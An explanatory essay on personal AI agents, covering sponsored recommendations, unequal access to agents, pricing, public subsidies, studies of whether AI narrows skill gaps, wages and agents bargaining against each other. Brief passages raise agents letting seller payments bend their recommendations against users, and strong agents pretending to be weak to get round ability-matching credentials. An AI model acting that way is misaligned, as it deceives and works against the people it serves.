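A lawyer or a real estate agent generally has a legal duty to put the client's interests first. Software can't owe such a duty, and no general rule in the US or the EU imposes one on the company that provides it. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute warn that AI assistants could undermine the standards of quality and liability that govern professionals. A user who takes a tenancy dispute to her AI agent instead of a lawyer may get good advice, but without the protection of having hired a lawyer.

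Existing law deals mainly with deception. The Federal Trade Commission can act against US companies that mislead consumers, and EU law prohibits companies from hiding that a seller has paid for a higher place in search results. A provider that discloses its commissions may therefore be free to let them influence its agent. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report by Sally Hubbard for the Open Markets Institute, argues that policymakers must ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when agents are working for a corporation.

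Disclosure is easier to enforce but may accomplish little. In the e-book experiment, warnings and labels had no clear effect on how many people chose a sponsored book. A duty of loyalty would address the recommendation itself, but a strict one might eliminate free, ad-funded agents, which some people would prefer to paying $20 a month.

A narrower rule could allow advertising next to an agent's recommendations but forbid payments from changing them. A user couldn't tell from a single purchase whether her provider was complying, but an auditor could test whether the agent chose a different product when one of the options had a sponsor.

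## Who gets an agent, how good and how many

Researchers use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in the availability, quality and quantity of people's agents. Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all. Quality is how capable the agent is, and the difference in capability between two people's agents is the agent quality gap. Quantity is how many agents a person can run at once, or how much work they will do for her.

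Quantity matters more for agents than for most earlier technology. Someone who can pay for enough computing can have fifty agents write to fifty landlords while she sleeps, whereas someone with an expensive laptop still has to write each letter herself. Agents also compete directly with one another. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when a weak agent negotiates with a strong one, the weak agent's user predictably loses out.

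### How the gaps multiply

Suppose two neighbors, Rosa and Ines, use agents to claim refunds. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of such a claim, in which an agent notices that a television the user has just bought is now $300 cheaper and asks the shop to refund the difference. Most refunds are smaller, so say that each successful claim is worth $25. Then

yearly refunds = months with an agent × claims per month × success rate × $25

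| | Rosa | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Months with an agent | 12 | 6 |
| Claims per month | 4 | 2 |
| Success rate | 60% | 30% |
| Yearly refunds | $720 | $90 |

Ines has half of what Rosa has in each respect but gets an eighth of the money. If a charity paid for her agent during the other six months, she would get $180, still only a quarter of what Rosa gets.

The gaps multiply because there are many refunds to claim. If each neighbor wanted only one thing, such as an appointment with any dentist who takes her insurance, they would do almost equally well with the same success rates. Ines's agent, with 12 attempts a year, would have a 98.6% chance of succeeding at least once.

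### Who pays for AI

About 2.9% of US consumers were paying for at least one major AI service by April 2026, according to an analysis of card records going back to January 2021 in *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026). Of all consumers, 2.4% were paying OpenAI and 0.5% were paying Anthropic. Nearly all subscribers had plans costing $30 a month or less. People earning over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely as older people.

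Low earners were less likely to pay than the average consumer, but even among high earners, fewer than 5% paid. The true gap in payment rates may be wider. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, explains that the researchers counted only months in which a person made at least 20 card transactions, which reduced the sample from 174 million consumers to 82 million. This made the card they saw more likely to be the person's main one, but it left out people who mostly use cash, many of whom are presumably poor. The figures also leave out subscriptions that employers pay for, which probably go mostly to office workers.

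Far more people use AI without paying than pay for it. Nearly half of US adults use chatbots, most often to look up information, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. Worldwide, ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one subscriber for every twelve users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). OpenAI reported 50 million subscribers in February, excluding business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts business users at more than 9 million at that time. Including them, the increase since February was closer to 70% than 100%.

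Many free users may have little reason to pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to measure how much US adults would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The mean was $124.50, but the median was $11.40, up from $3.40 eight months earlier. A minority of people therefore value chatbots very highly, while at least half would give them up for less than the price of a $20 subscription. Agents might be worth more to many of these people, since the new phone contract in the earlier example alone saves its user $15 a month.

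### Switching and competition

People who do pay often stop. In the study by Egan and colleagues, between 20% and 45% of customers were still paying the same provider after a year. OpenAI, which kept the most, still had 77% of new subscribers after one month and about 45% after a year, whereas Netflix and Spotify keep nearly 70% for a year, according to IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). Some of those who left went to a rival. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users switching to it or renewing rose by about 25% that month.

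Egan and colleagues used these patterns to estimate a model of demand. They found a price elasticity of about −4.6, which means that a provider that raised its $20 subscription to $21 would lose about a fifth of its paying users. People differed much more in how much they valued AI than in which provider they preferred, and they increasingly treated the services as substitutes. Paying for several services at once was common but became less so as each provider's models improved.

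If providers can't charge much more than their costs, users keep most of the benefit, which is good news for people with little money. Egan and colleagues expect prices to stay close to costs unless one provider's models become much better than the rest.

But their data end in April 2026, just before personal AI agents became a consumer product. An agent that has information about its user's accounts and habits is harder to leave than a chatbot. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, suggests that connections to a user's other services, such as Google's links from Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, may be what keeps subscribers. If so, customers will be less likely to leave agents than they were to leave chatbots, and providers will have more room to raise prices.

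### What free, standard and top plans buy

The lowest price of a personal plan that includes OpenAI's Dots fell from $100 a month (Pro) to $20 (Plus) in nine weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Ortiz that Dots started with Pro subscribers partly because the agents need so much computing. OpenAI attributes the change to more efficient models. Dots now send different tasks to different models, and one of the newer ones, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI measured this with LifeVal, its own test of errands such as booking classes and ordering groceries.

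Adults in the US can use Meta's Muse for free. OpenAI's Dots come with ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and business plans, but OpenAI does not list them for the free plan or for Go, which is cheaper than Plus. Pro costs $80 more than Plus and has higher limits, which heavy users may want. OpenAI also often introduces new features on its expensive plans first.

Researchers could measure the quality gap between free and paid agents by giving both the same hundred errands and counting how many each completes correctly, since a list of features doesn't show how large the gap is. They could also record which agents people at different income levels use, because a large gap matters less if almost nobody has the best agent.

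Today's prices may not last either. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. Investors are therefore covering much of its costs, and if they stop, subscribers may have to pay more or accept tighter limits.

### Differences between countries

Where a user lives can matter as much as what she can afford. Muse and Claude Duet both started only in the United States. Plus subscribers elsewhere can now have a Dot, but *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes approving a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet as a feature for US subscribers. A subscriber in France may therefore have to buy the train ticket her agent finds herself.

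In Japan, ChatGPT Plus costs 3,000 yen a month and Pro at least 16,800 yen, according to Impress Watch's *OpenAI、常時稼働AIエージェント「dots」をChatGPT Plusに開放 機能も強化* (2026). Similar prices are a much heavier burden in poor countries. A subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, which is 0.4% of a $60,000 income but 8% of a $3,000 one.

ChatGPT has nevertheless spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because people can use it in ordinary language. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also describes an increasingly global user base. Its data combine free and paid plans, so they are evidence that more people have access to AI, but not that they have equally good AI.

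Governments could widen the differences between countries, for instance by letting companies export only weaker versions of their agents. In June 2026, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable, a leading model, offline worldwide for nearly three weeks, according to Axios.

### When a cheap agent is enough

Adequate agents are getting cheaper, but agents produce better results when they use more computing, which favors people who can spend more.

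Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help to lower prices. The best ones are only some months behind the leading closed models. Running them still requires computing power, but many companies can provide it, which limits what the providers of closed models can charge. A government or company also can't easily take away a model that people have already downloaded.

For much everyday work, the strongest model isn't worth its price. On OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure, which both sell access to models from several companies, most demand is for models well below the strongest, and considerably weaker ones dominate translation.

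Comparing prices is an example of a task with diminishing returns. Suppose offers for a phone contract are spread evenly between $30 and $60 a month. If an agent checks n of them at random, the cheapest will cost on average

$30 + $30/(n + 1)

A single offer costs $45 a month on average, the best of ten costs $32.73, and the best of a hundred costs $30.30. Checking the first ten offers brings most of the saving, and checking another ninety saves only $2.43 more. The limit is even clearer for simple bookings and forms, because more computing can't improve a date the agent has already entered correctly.

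Extra computing is worth much more when a single attempt usually fails but a success is easy to recognize. If an agent solves a hard problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of solving it in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. Success is often easy to recognize in mathematics and programming, because software can check a proof or test a program. Software can't yet judge ring designs reliably, so a client who paid for a hundred of them would still have to look through them herself.

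Diminishing returns offer less protection in a contest. If two people want the same apartment, an excellent application can still lose to one that arrived a minute earlier. When the price of computing falls to a seventh, a person with $20 and a person with $2,000 can each buy seven times as much as before, so the richer person can still buy a hundred times as much as the other. That gap could decide who gets the apartment, though it makes almost no difference to their phone bills.

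### Models that money can't buy

Some of the strongest models are not for sale to the public. Anthropic's Mythos is more powerful than Fable, but as of July 2026 only a small number of trusted organizations could use it, according to Axios. OpenAI previewed Sol with trusted partners and selected organizations before releasing it more widely. AI companies' staff can use models even earlier, as OpenAI employees did with GPT-6 Astra.

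The size of this gap depends on how long the public waits. At the pace of progress that Metavert estimates, an organization that got each model six months early could give its agents software tasks more than two and a half times as long as anyone else could. By the time the public got the same model, the organization would have a newer one.

A user doesn't need Mythos to change a phone contract. Lacking access to it becomes more serious if she is negotiating or in a dispute with an organization selected for early access, because she can't get an agent as good at any price. For example, an insurer with early access could use Mythos to examine claims from customers whose agents run on older models.

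Releasing every model to everyone at once would remove this advantage, but it could also give criminals a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. Giving such a model first to the people who maintain widely used software can protect users who never touch it. That is a good reason to give early access to a company that maintains web browsers, but not to an insurer that would use the model to examine claims.

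### Public agents and computing allowances

Electricity is a precedent for closing this kind of gap with public money. In 1930, nearly 90% of urban homes in the US had electricity, compared with roughly 10% of farms, because private utilities earned little from running lines to scattered customers. Federal loans eventually paid for many of those lines. Axios suggests that the AI divide may be even harder to close, since access to the best models is scarce and expensive and most people don't know what to do with them. But one part is easier, because a provider can serve a new user who already has a phone and an internet connection without running a line to her house.

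Supporters of universal access sometimes argue from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things people need whatever their aims in life. If an agent is a primary good, everyone should have one capable enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones. A government could provide these agents itself, pay for private ones, or give everyone an allowance of computing power.

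A public agent would not need to earn commissions or sell advertising. This may be a better argument for one than price, since Muse already has a free tier. But governments have a mixed record with digital services, and a single public provider could become as hard to replace as a private monopoly. It would also have its own conflict of interest. A woman appealing against the loss of her disability benefit might reasonably hesitate to rely on an agent run by the government that took it away. An independent body with a legal duty to users could run the agent instead, and the benefits office could be denied access to their data.

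If the government paid for private agents, people could choose their provider. At the full price of $20 a month, this would cost $24 billion a year for every 100 million people, although the government could presumably negotiate a bulk discount. Providers might still earn money from sellers, unless the government refused to pay for agents from providers that did.

A computing allowance would address quantity most directly, since people could use it to run more agents or to run one for longer. It would most benefit people who already know how to use it. Many others might prefer cash. If $20 of computing is worth only $11.40 to someone, the median value that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for a month of chatbots, giving her the computing instead of $20 in cash wastes $8.60. Letting people sell their allowance would solve this problem, but it would also let the rich buy computing from the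 poor. An allowance also wouldn't give people access to models that developers keep private.

None of these policies would equalize results in a contest. Giving everyone an adequate agent would help Ines claim her refunds, because Rosa's refunds don't reduce hers, but it wouldn't give her an equal chance at an apartment Rosa also wanted. Some researchers therefore propose credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions this idea alongside guaranteed baseline services, but expresses doubt that a solution will come easily. A tenant in an existing dispute can't switch to a landlord with a weaker agent, and strong agents might pretend to be weak. The same paper points out that agents could reduce another kind of inequality, the power online platforms have over their users, so restricting agents too heavily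 could leave people worse off.

Timing a subsidy is also difficult. A government that had designed one in September around a $100 agent would have had to revise it by December. If a government waits until prices settle, people without agents may already have fallen behind, and a few providers may be hard to displace. It could start where the state itself makes an agent necessary. For instance, if a benefits office introduced a procedure that most people could manage only with an agent, it could supply one with the form and keep a staffed desk for anyone who didn't want it.

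## Whether the same agent narrows or widens gaps between people

If a government gave everyone an equally good agent with the same limits on its use, people would still get different results because they would bring different skills, savings, friends and problems to it. Whether the gaps between them narrowed would depend on how the agent's ability combined with their own.

### A floor, a multiplier and a replacement

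Say Ana, Ben and Carla would score 40, 60 and 90 on a task if they did it alone.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Gap between top and bottom | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 40 | 60 | 90 | 50 | 2.25 |
| Agent sets a floor of 70 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 1.29 |
| Agent doubles each score | 80 | 120 | 180 | 100 | 2.25 |
| Agent scores 95 by itself | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 1 |

In the floor model, people hand over the task if the agent is better at it than they are, so Ana and Ben hand it over and Carla does it herself. In the multiplier model, the agent doubles each person's score, so the gap in points doubles but the ratio stays the same. If the agent scores 95 by itself, all three should leave the task to it, and their skill stops affecting the result. Who does well then depends on other resources.

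Whether doubling everyone's score makes things worse for Ana depends on what she wants. If the points are dollars, she has $40 more to spend on groceries. But if she and Carla want the same apartment, Carla can now outbid her by $100 instead of $50.

Most jobs consist of several tasks, and an agent may be good at only some of them. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model workers who either do each task themselves or delegate it. The effect on inequality depends on how the technology's skill compares with the workers', and on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. In many of the cases they study, inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves.

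An agent can close the gap between two people and then, as it improves, open a new one. For example, one baker scores 80 at baking and 20 at bookkeeping, a total of 100, while her rival scores 65 at both, a total of 130. An agent that scores 50 at bookkeeping raises her total to 130 but doesn't help her rival, who already keeps books better than that, so the two are level. An agent that scores 80 raises her total to 160 and her rival's to 145, so she is now ahead by 15.

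### Experiments with chatbots

The first large experiments mostly fitted the floor model. In a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, a company gradually gave 5,172 customer-support workers an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. The workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers improved by about 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained little, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). *Who the Agent Rewards* (ZR Research, 2026) explains that the assistant had learned what the best workers did and passed this on to everyone else, which was little help to the best workers.

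In an online writing experiment with 444 college-educated professionals, Noy and Zhang gave some of them ChatGPT. It raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time they took by about 0.83 standard deviations. Weaker writers gained more. By September 2023, Willison had posted a passage describing AI as "a skills leveler for a huge range of professional work."

A larger percentage gain for weaker workers doesn't always narrow the gap in points between their scores and those of stronger workers. In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI raised weaker performers' scores by 43% and stronger performers' by 17%. With those gains, the gap narrows only if the weaker group started with more than about 40% of the stronger group's score. On a task that looked no harder than the others but that the AI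 was bad at, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, so AI raises the minimum standard of work only if people can tell when to rely on it.

Otis and colleagues found a very different pattern when they gave entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI business assistant. It had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost. A floor on performance can't explain the losses, because it wouldn't make anyone do worse. One likely reason for the difference is that a support worker receives a customer's question and a suggested answer, whereas an entrepreneur has to decide what to ask and whether the advice suits her business.

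These experiments all compared people who did similar work. Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with different amounts of education. Each received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, and had to study several sources of information and reply with a diagnosis and a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Participants could earn up to about $18 in supermarket gift cards for good answers.

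Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher on this task than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which reduced the gap to 0.139. Less educated people with AI therefore scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than more educated people without it.

The gap didn't disappear, partly because the more educated people wrote more detailed requests and organized the work better. It grew again, to 0.2 standard deviations, when everyone answered further questions without AI. The less educated people who had used AI still did slightly better on those questions than the less educated people who hadn't. Among people who had relied heavily on the assistant, those who had also worked hard themselves did much better afterward.

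This difference could grow over time. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people with an early advantage put in more effort and so become more skilled, until the population splits into groups with very different skills. The experiment by Cruces and colleagues took about 21 minutes, which is too short to test this.

### Agents that complete whole tasks

These early tools gave advice, and people did the work. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether less experienced people would still gain the most once agents could carry out whole jobs on their own. Most of the evidence since then comes from programming, where people have used such agents the longest.

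Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study, covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Users rated as novices had successes confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those with at least an intermediate understanding. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

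Training in programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Unlike a programmer who doesn't know accounting rules, an accountant who has never written a program can tell the agent exactly which rules her accounts must follow and notice when it breaks one.

Everyone in Anthropic's study had the agent, and Anthropic did not measure how they would have done without it. The difference between novices and experts therefore does not show that agents widen gaps, although ZR Research treats it as evidence that they do. If novices would have succeeded 1% of the time on their own and experts 20%, then the rates of 15% and 33% with the agent would mean that the gap had barely changed, from 19 points to 18, and that the ratio had fallen from 20 to about 2. Claude also judged both expertise and success from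 the same transcripts, and it counted corrections from the user as a sign of expertise. A session that went well for some other reason could have made its user look more knowledgeable.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines the introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026 at Microsoft, which had records from before its engineers got agents. Engineers who adopted either tool completed about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have. Junior engineers and senior managers gained more, in percentage terms, than engineers in the middle. Perhaps the agents gave the junior engineers some of the knowledge they lacked and saved the managers some time. However, the engineers chose when to use the agents and may have used them most in weeks when their work was easier.

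Agents also let people work outside their specialty. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers who started using Claude Code. They had worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month, and used 2.5 more in the month they adopted it. Developers who had used few languages started two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who had used many. Some may have installed Claude Code because they had already decided to start a project in an unfamiliar language. In Quispe and Xu's explanatory model, an agent's work is worth nothing to someone who can't specify what she wants and check what she gets.

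Experienced developers seem more comfortable handing work to an agent. Schulz, whose company makes the programming tool Cursor, summarizes a study of it in *The productivity impact of coding agents*. Junior developers accepted more of Cursor's autocomplete suggestions, but senior developers accepted more of its agent's work and were more likely to plan before asking for code. Senior developers may write better instructions, or be more confident that they can spot a mistake.

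Whether an agent narrows or widens gaps also depends on which part of the job it leaves to people. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment with 3,144 customers and 40 human sellers. For some customers, a chatbot first handled the routine part of the conversation and filtered out those who weren't interested. Skilled sellers worked as fast as before or faster. Less skilled sellers became slower because they got only the difficult customers, and they reported stress and lower morale.

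An agent can therefore bring everyone up to a minimum level in one skill while increasing the effect of another. Suppose two shop owners can each try two new ideas a month, and an agent lets them each try twenty. A good idea earns $200 and a bad one loses $100. Half of one owner's ideas are good, so her monthly profit rises from $100 to $1,000. Only a quarter of the other owner's ideas are good, so her monthly loss grows from $50 to $500. The agent leaves them equally able to carry out ideas but makes their judgment matter more. Something similar may have happened to the entrepreneurs in Kenya.

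### Advantages that survive equal agents

In *AI -> inequality++*, the blogger near compares AI to gyms. Most Americans have access to a gym, but a small number of people are several times stronger than average. Near expects AI to widen gaps in the same way, but also to leave most people better off. The comparison works best for agents that need effort and skill from their users. An agent that scores 95 by itself would give everyone about the same result, though some people would still have several advantages over others.

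The effect of capital is the easiest to measure. Suppose everyone's agent finds an investment that pays 8% a year instead of 5%. The difference is worth $30 a year to someone with $1,000 and $3,000 a year to someone with $100,000, so an agent that equalizes investing skill still widens the gap in dollars between them. Similarly, a tenant whose agent finds that buying a home would cost her less than renting still needs the money for a deposit.

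Contacts influence whether people use even a free tool. In one part of the Microsoft study, all the engineers could use Copilot CLI, but their odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had recently used it than if none had. For an engineer who would otherwise have a 5% chance of trying it, that would mean about 14%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues caution that the pattern may arise because similar engineers work near one another. Outside work, a friend can also mention a job the employer never advertises, or vouch for someone the employer has never met.

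A good reputation could become more or less valuable. Once everyone can send a well-written proposal, clients may rely more on people they already trust. But in the study of Upwork freelancers, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting who would be hired, and price became more useful. Reputation may lose value where clients can easily judge the work, as with a short product description, and keep it where mistakes take years to appear, as with a roof.

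Private information keeps its value because an agent can't search for what nobody has written down. Two fruit sellers with the same agent get the same forecast of apple prices, but one of them has a cousin who saw frost in the orchards this morning. If agents make public information equally available to everyone, a larger share of the remaining advantage will come from personal contacts.

An agent can make up for some of the effects of poor health. Suppose a man's illness leaves him able to work two hours a day, while his healthy neighbor can work eight. If each has an agent that adds the equivalent of six hours of desk work, their totals rise to eight and fourteen hours, and the neighbor gets 1.75 times as much done instead of four times as much. But if agents make desk work almost worthless, and clients pay mainly for work like pruning hedges, the illness will cost the man more income than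 it did before.

An agent's results also depend on how well its user knows what to ask for. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained over a used car. Everyone had the same goal, to win as much as possible of the $4,000 between the car's trade-in value and its price at a dealer. They could test their instructions as often as they liked. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Users' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about these characteristics, and the text of the instructions explained 63%. Better models made little difference.

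Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent "machine fluency" and think it may be a new source of inequality. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes a similar result among students who used AI to study. Both weak and strong students gained, and the gap between them did not widen, but a new gap opened between students who were good at working with AI and those who weren't. Beginners gained more than others only if they were good at working with AI.

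This advantage might fade. An agent that interviews its user can raise some of the questions the user didn't think of, and people can copy one another's instructions much more easily than they can acquire family connections or wealth. But part of the skill of using an agent is deciding which tasks not to give it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and 99 survey answers, found that experienced developers used agents for simple and repetitive work but not for complex tasks or the most important parts of a program. Agents have improved since then, so developers have to keep reconsidering which tasks to delegate.

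### When everyone can sell the same work

An agent that can do a whole job by itself may raise its user's income only until competitors get the same agent. For example, a bookkeeper who charges ten clients $300 a month each would earn $2,900 a month for very little effort if an agent did the work for $10 a client. But other bookkeepers can get the same agent and cut their prices. The price might settle at $25, which covers the agent and $15 for a quick check by a person. Her ten clients would then bring her $150 a month. To earn $2,900 again, she would need about 193 clients, and she would have to compete with other bookkeepers for them.

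The money now stays with the clients, who each save $275 a month. A seller who owns an agent can charge more than the agent costs only if she has something that other people with the same agent lack, such as a client's trust or knowledge of an unusual business. The bookkeeper still gains when her agent lowers her own phone bill, because she doesn't have to sell that work to anyone.

App developers already face this problem. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that three generations of AI tools together raised the number of code changes developers made by about 180%. Less active developers gained more, as in a floor model. But the number of finished releases rose by only 30%. The number of new apps rose in most of four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. If twice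 as many apps compete for the same amount of use, the average app gets half as much.

A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether those apps were bad or whether people hadn't found them. Either way, more people can now make an app, but having an audience has not become more common. They also cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

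### Wages

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models how AI agents might affect wages. People in the model differ in the share of problems they can solve. Those who know less do routine work and take the problems they can't solve to those who know more. AI agents all solve the same share of problems, and any company can rent them.

Because anyone can rent an agent and set it to work alone, competition raises the rent until it equals everything the agent produces alone. That income goes to whoever owns the computers. A person who supervises agents earns only what she adds:

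supervisor's income = number of agents × (share of problems she can solve − share the agents can solve)

Suppose agents solve 85% of problems, and a woman who can solve 95% has time to help 13 agents. If we measure her income by the additional problems solved because of her work, she earns 13 × 0.10 = 1.3 by helping them, compared with 0.95 if she works alone. If the agents improve to 94%, helping even 30 of them would earn her only 0.3, so she would do better alone.

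In this model, a person who can solve exactly as many problems as the agents always loses. The most knowledgeable people gain as long as they are better than the agents, because agents do routine work for them cheaply, but they lose if agents equal the best human. The least knowledgeable gain only if the agents are good enough, because agents compete with them for routine work but can also help them with hard problems.

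The results change if AI can only give advice. It then doesn't compete for routine work, and the least knowledgeable people gain the most, though the economy produces less in total. Ide and Talamàs use this difference to reconcile the conflicting evidence on who gains from AI. The tools in the early experiments gave advice and helped novices, whereas agents that do the work can replace novices. However, the model treats each solved problem as equally valuable no matter how many are solved, so it leaves out falling prices, which matter to the bookkeeper.

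Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps — But Does That Mean It Reduces Inequality?*, criticizes the experiments for giving everyone the same task. At a law firm, a junior lawyer drafts memos while a partner looks after clients, and AI is better at the memos. The experiments also couldn't record a company's decision not to hire the junior lawyer. Lichtinger's research with Hosseini found that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted generative AI, compared with companies that didn't, while senior employment barely changed. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* warns that people may then stop building expertise, since they build it partly by doing junior work.

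AI can let more people into well-paid jobs. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes a "productivity–scarcity race", in which AI makes workers more productive but their expertise less scarce. Suppose a town spends $1 million a year on tax advice from ten advisers, who earn $100,000 each. With AI, twenty people who earned $25,000 elsewhere can do the same job. If spending stays the same and is split equally, all thirty earn about $33,000. The newcomers gain, the original advisers lose two-thirds of their income, and the gap between them disappears. If advice becomes so useful that the town spends $4 million on it, all thirty earn about $133,000.

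Economists disagree about whether AI will do more to narrow gaps between people or to widen them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *The Turing Transformation*, argue that automating some tasks can enable a wider range of people to do the rest. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, which models how workers change jobs and learn new skills, predicts that AI will narrow wage inequality and raise average wages. Hosseini and Lichtinger, however, predict productivity gains that tend to favor jobs that are already well paid. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimate that AI complements highly skilled workers and their equipment, but that its role in production is still small. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* cites estimates that past automation caused about 50% to 70% of the increase in US wage inequality over four decades.

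These forecasts also depend on how much work stays with people. The self-employed gardener can earn little from writing quotes when copies of an agent can do it cheaply, but the agents can't prune. If cheap quotes bring in more clients, she can charge more for pruning, unless former office workers also take it up. If machines could prune too, their cost would limit what she could charge for any of her work.

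### Who owns the machines

Agents could move income from workers as a group to the people who own computers, land and companies, as well as changing wage gaps between workers. *AI the divergence*, by longyield, cites the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which warned that AI "may shift earnings from labour to capital owners". It also cites an analysis of 238 European regions in which more AI innovation was associated with a smaller share of income for workers. But the analysis uses data from 2000 to 2017, before ChatGPT, and the association does not prove that AI was the cause.

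One reply is that people will remain a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are strong complements in making software, because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. If a team can review four changes a day, having an agent write forty instead of ten won't help it release more, but adding a reviewer will. Companies would then compete for reviewers and pay them more. This protects workers only until agents can do the reviewing, but there is little sign of that yet. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10% and agents that work alongside a developer raised them by about 20%, which is nearly all of the 30% total increase, so agents that work on their own seem to have added very little.

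Another reply is that workers can gain even if their share shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60% of it. If agents raise production to 150 and the workers' share falls to 40%, workers still receive 60, while the owners' income rises from 40 to 90. If production reaches 200 and the workers' share stays at 40%, workers receive 80 and owners 120. The gain in production already includes the benefit of falling prices, so the $275 a month that some workers save on bookkeeping is not an additional gain.

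Giving everyone the same agent does little to change how the income from owning companies and computers is divided. A user who pays $20 a month rents her agent, and if everyone rents the same one, nobody can charge much for its work. A government that wanted everyone to share in the owners' gains would have to spread ownership more widely, or tax the income from it and pay some of it out.

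## Agents bargaining against agents

When a buyer and a seller both have agents, a better agent can win its user a larger share of the surplus at the other side's expense. It can also find a deal that is worth more to both sides. When agents bargain only over the price of a single item, they can do little except compete over shares.

### The upgrade race

Suppose Dana is selling a desk and would accept $40 or more for it. Omar would pay up to $100, so the surplus is $60. If their agents are equally good, the desk sells for $70, and Dana and Omar gain $30 each. If Dana's agent is better, the desk sells for $82, so she gains $42 and he gains $18. If Omar's agent is better, it sells for $58, so he gains $42 and she gains $18.

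The better agent costs an extra $5 for this sale. After paying for it, they gain:

| | Omar keeps his standard agent | Omar upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Dana keeps her standard agent | Dana $30, Omar $30 | Dana $18, Omar $37 |
| Dana upgrades | Dana $37, Omar $18 | Dana $25, Omar $25 |

Dana is $7 better off upgrading, whatever Omar does, and the same is true for him. So they both upgrade, the desk still sells for $70, and each ends up with $25 instead of $30. The $10 they lose between them goes to the agents' providers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

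If only Dana can afford the upgrade, Omar is left with $18. If both can, they would like to agree not to upgrade, but neither can easily check which agent the other uses. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, model the design of agents as a strategic game and show that everyone can end up worse off. They argue for mediation. For example, Dana and Omar could each tell a neutral program their limit and let it set the price halfway between the two limits, at $70. But Dana could raise the price to $80 by claiming that her limit was $60. If Omar claimed at the same time that his was $55, the program would find no deal.

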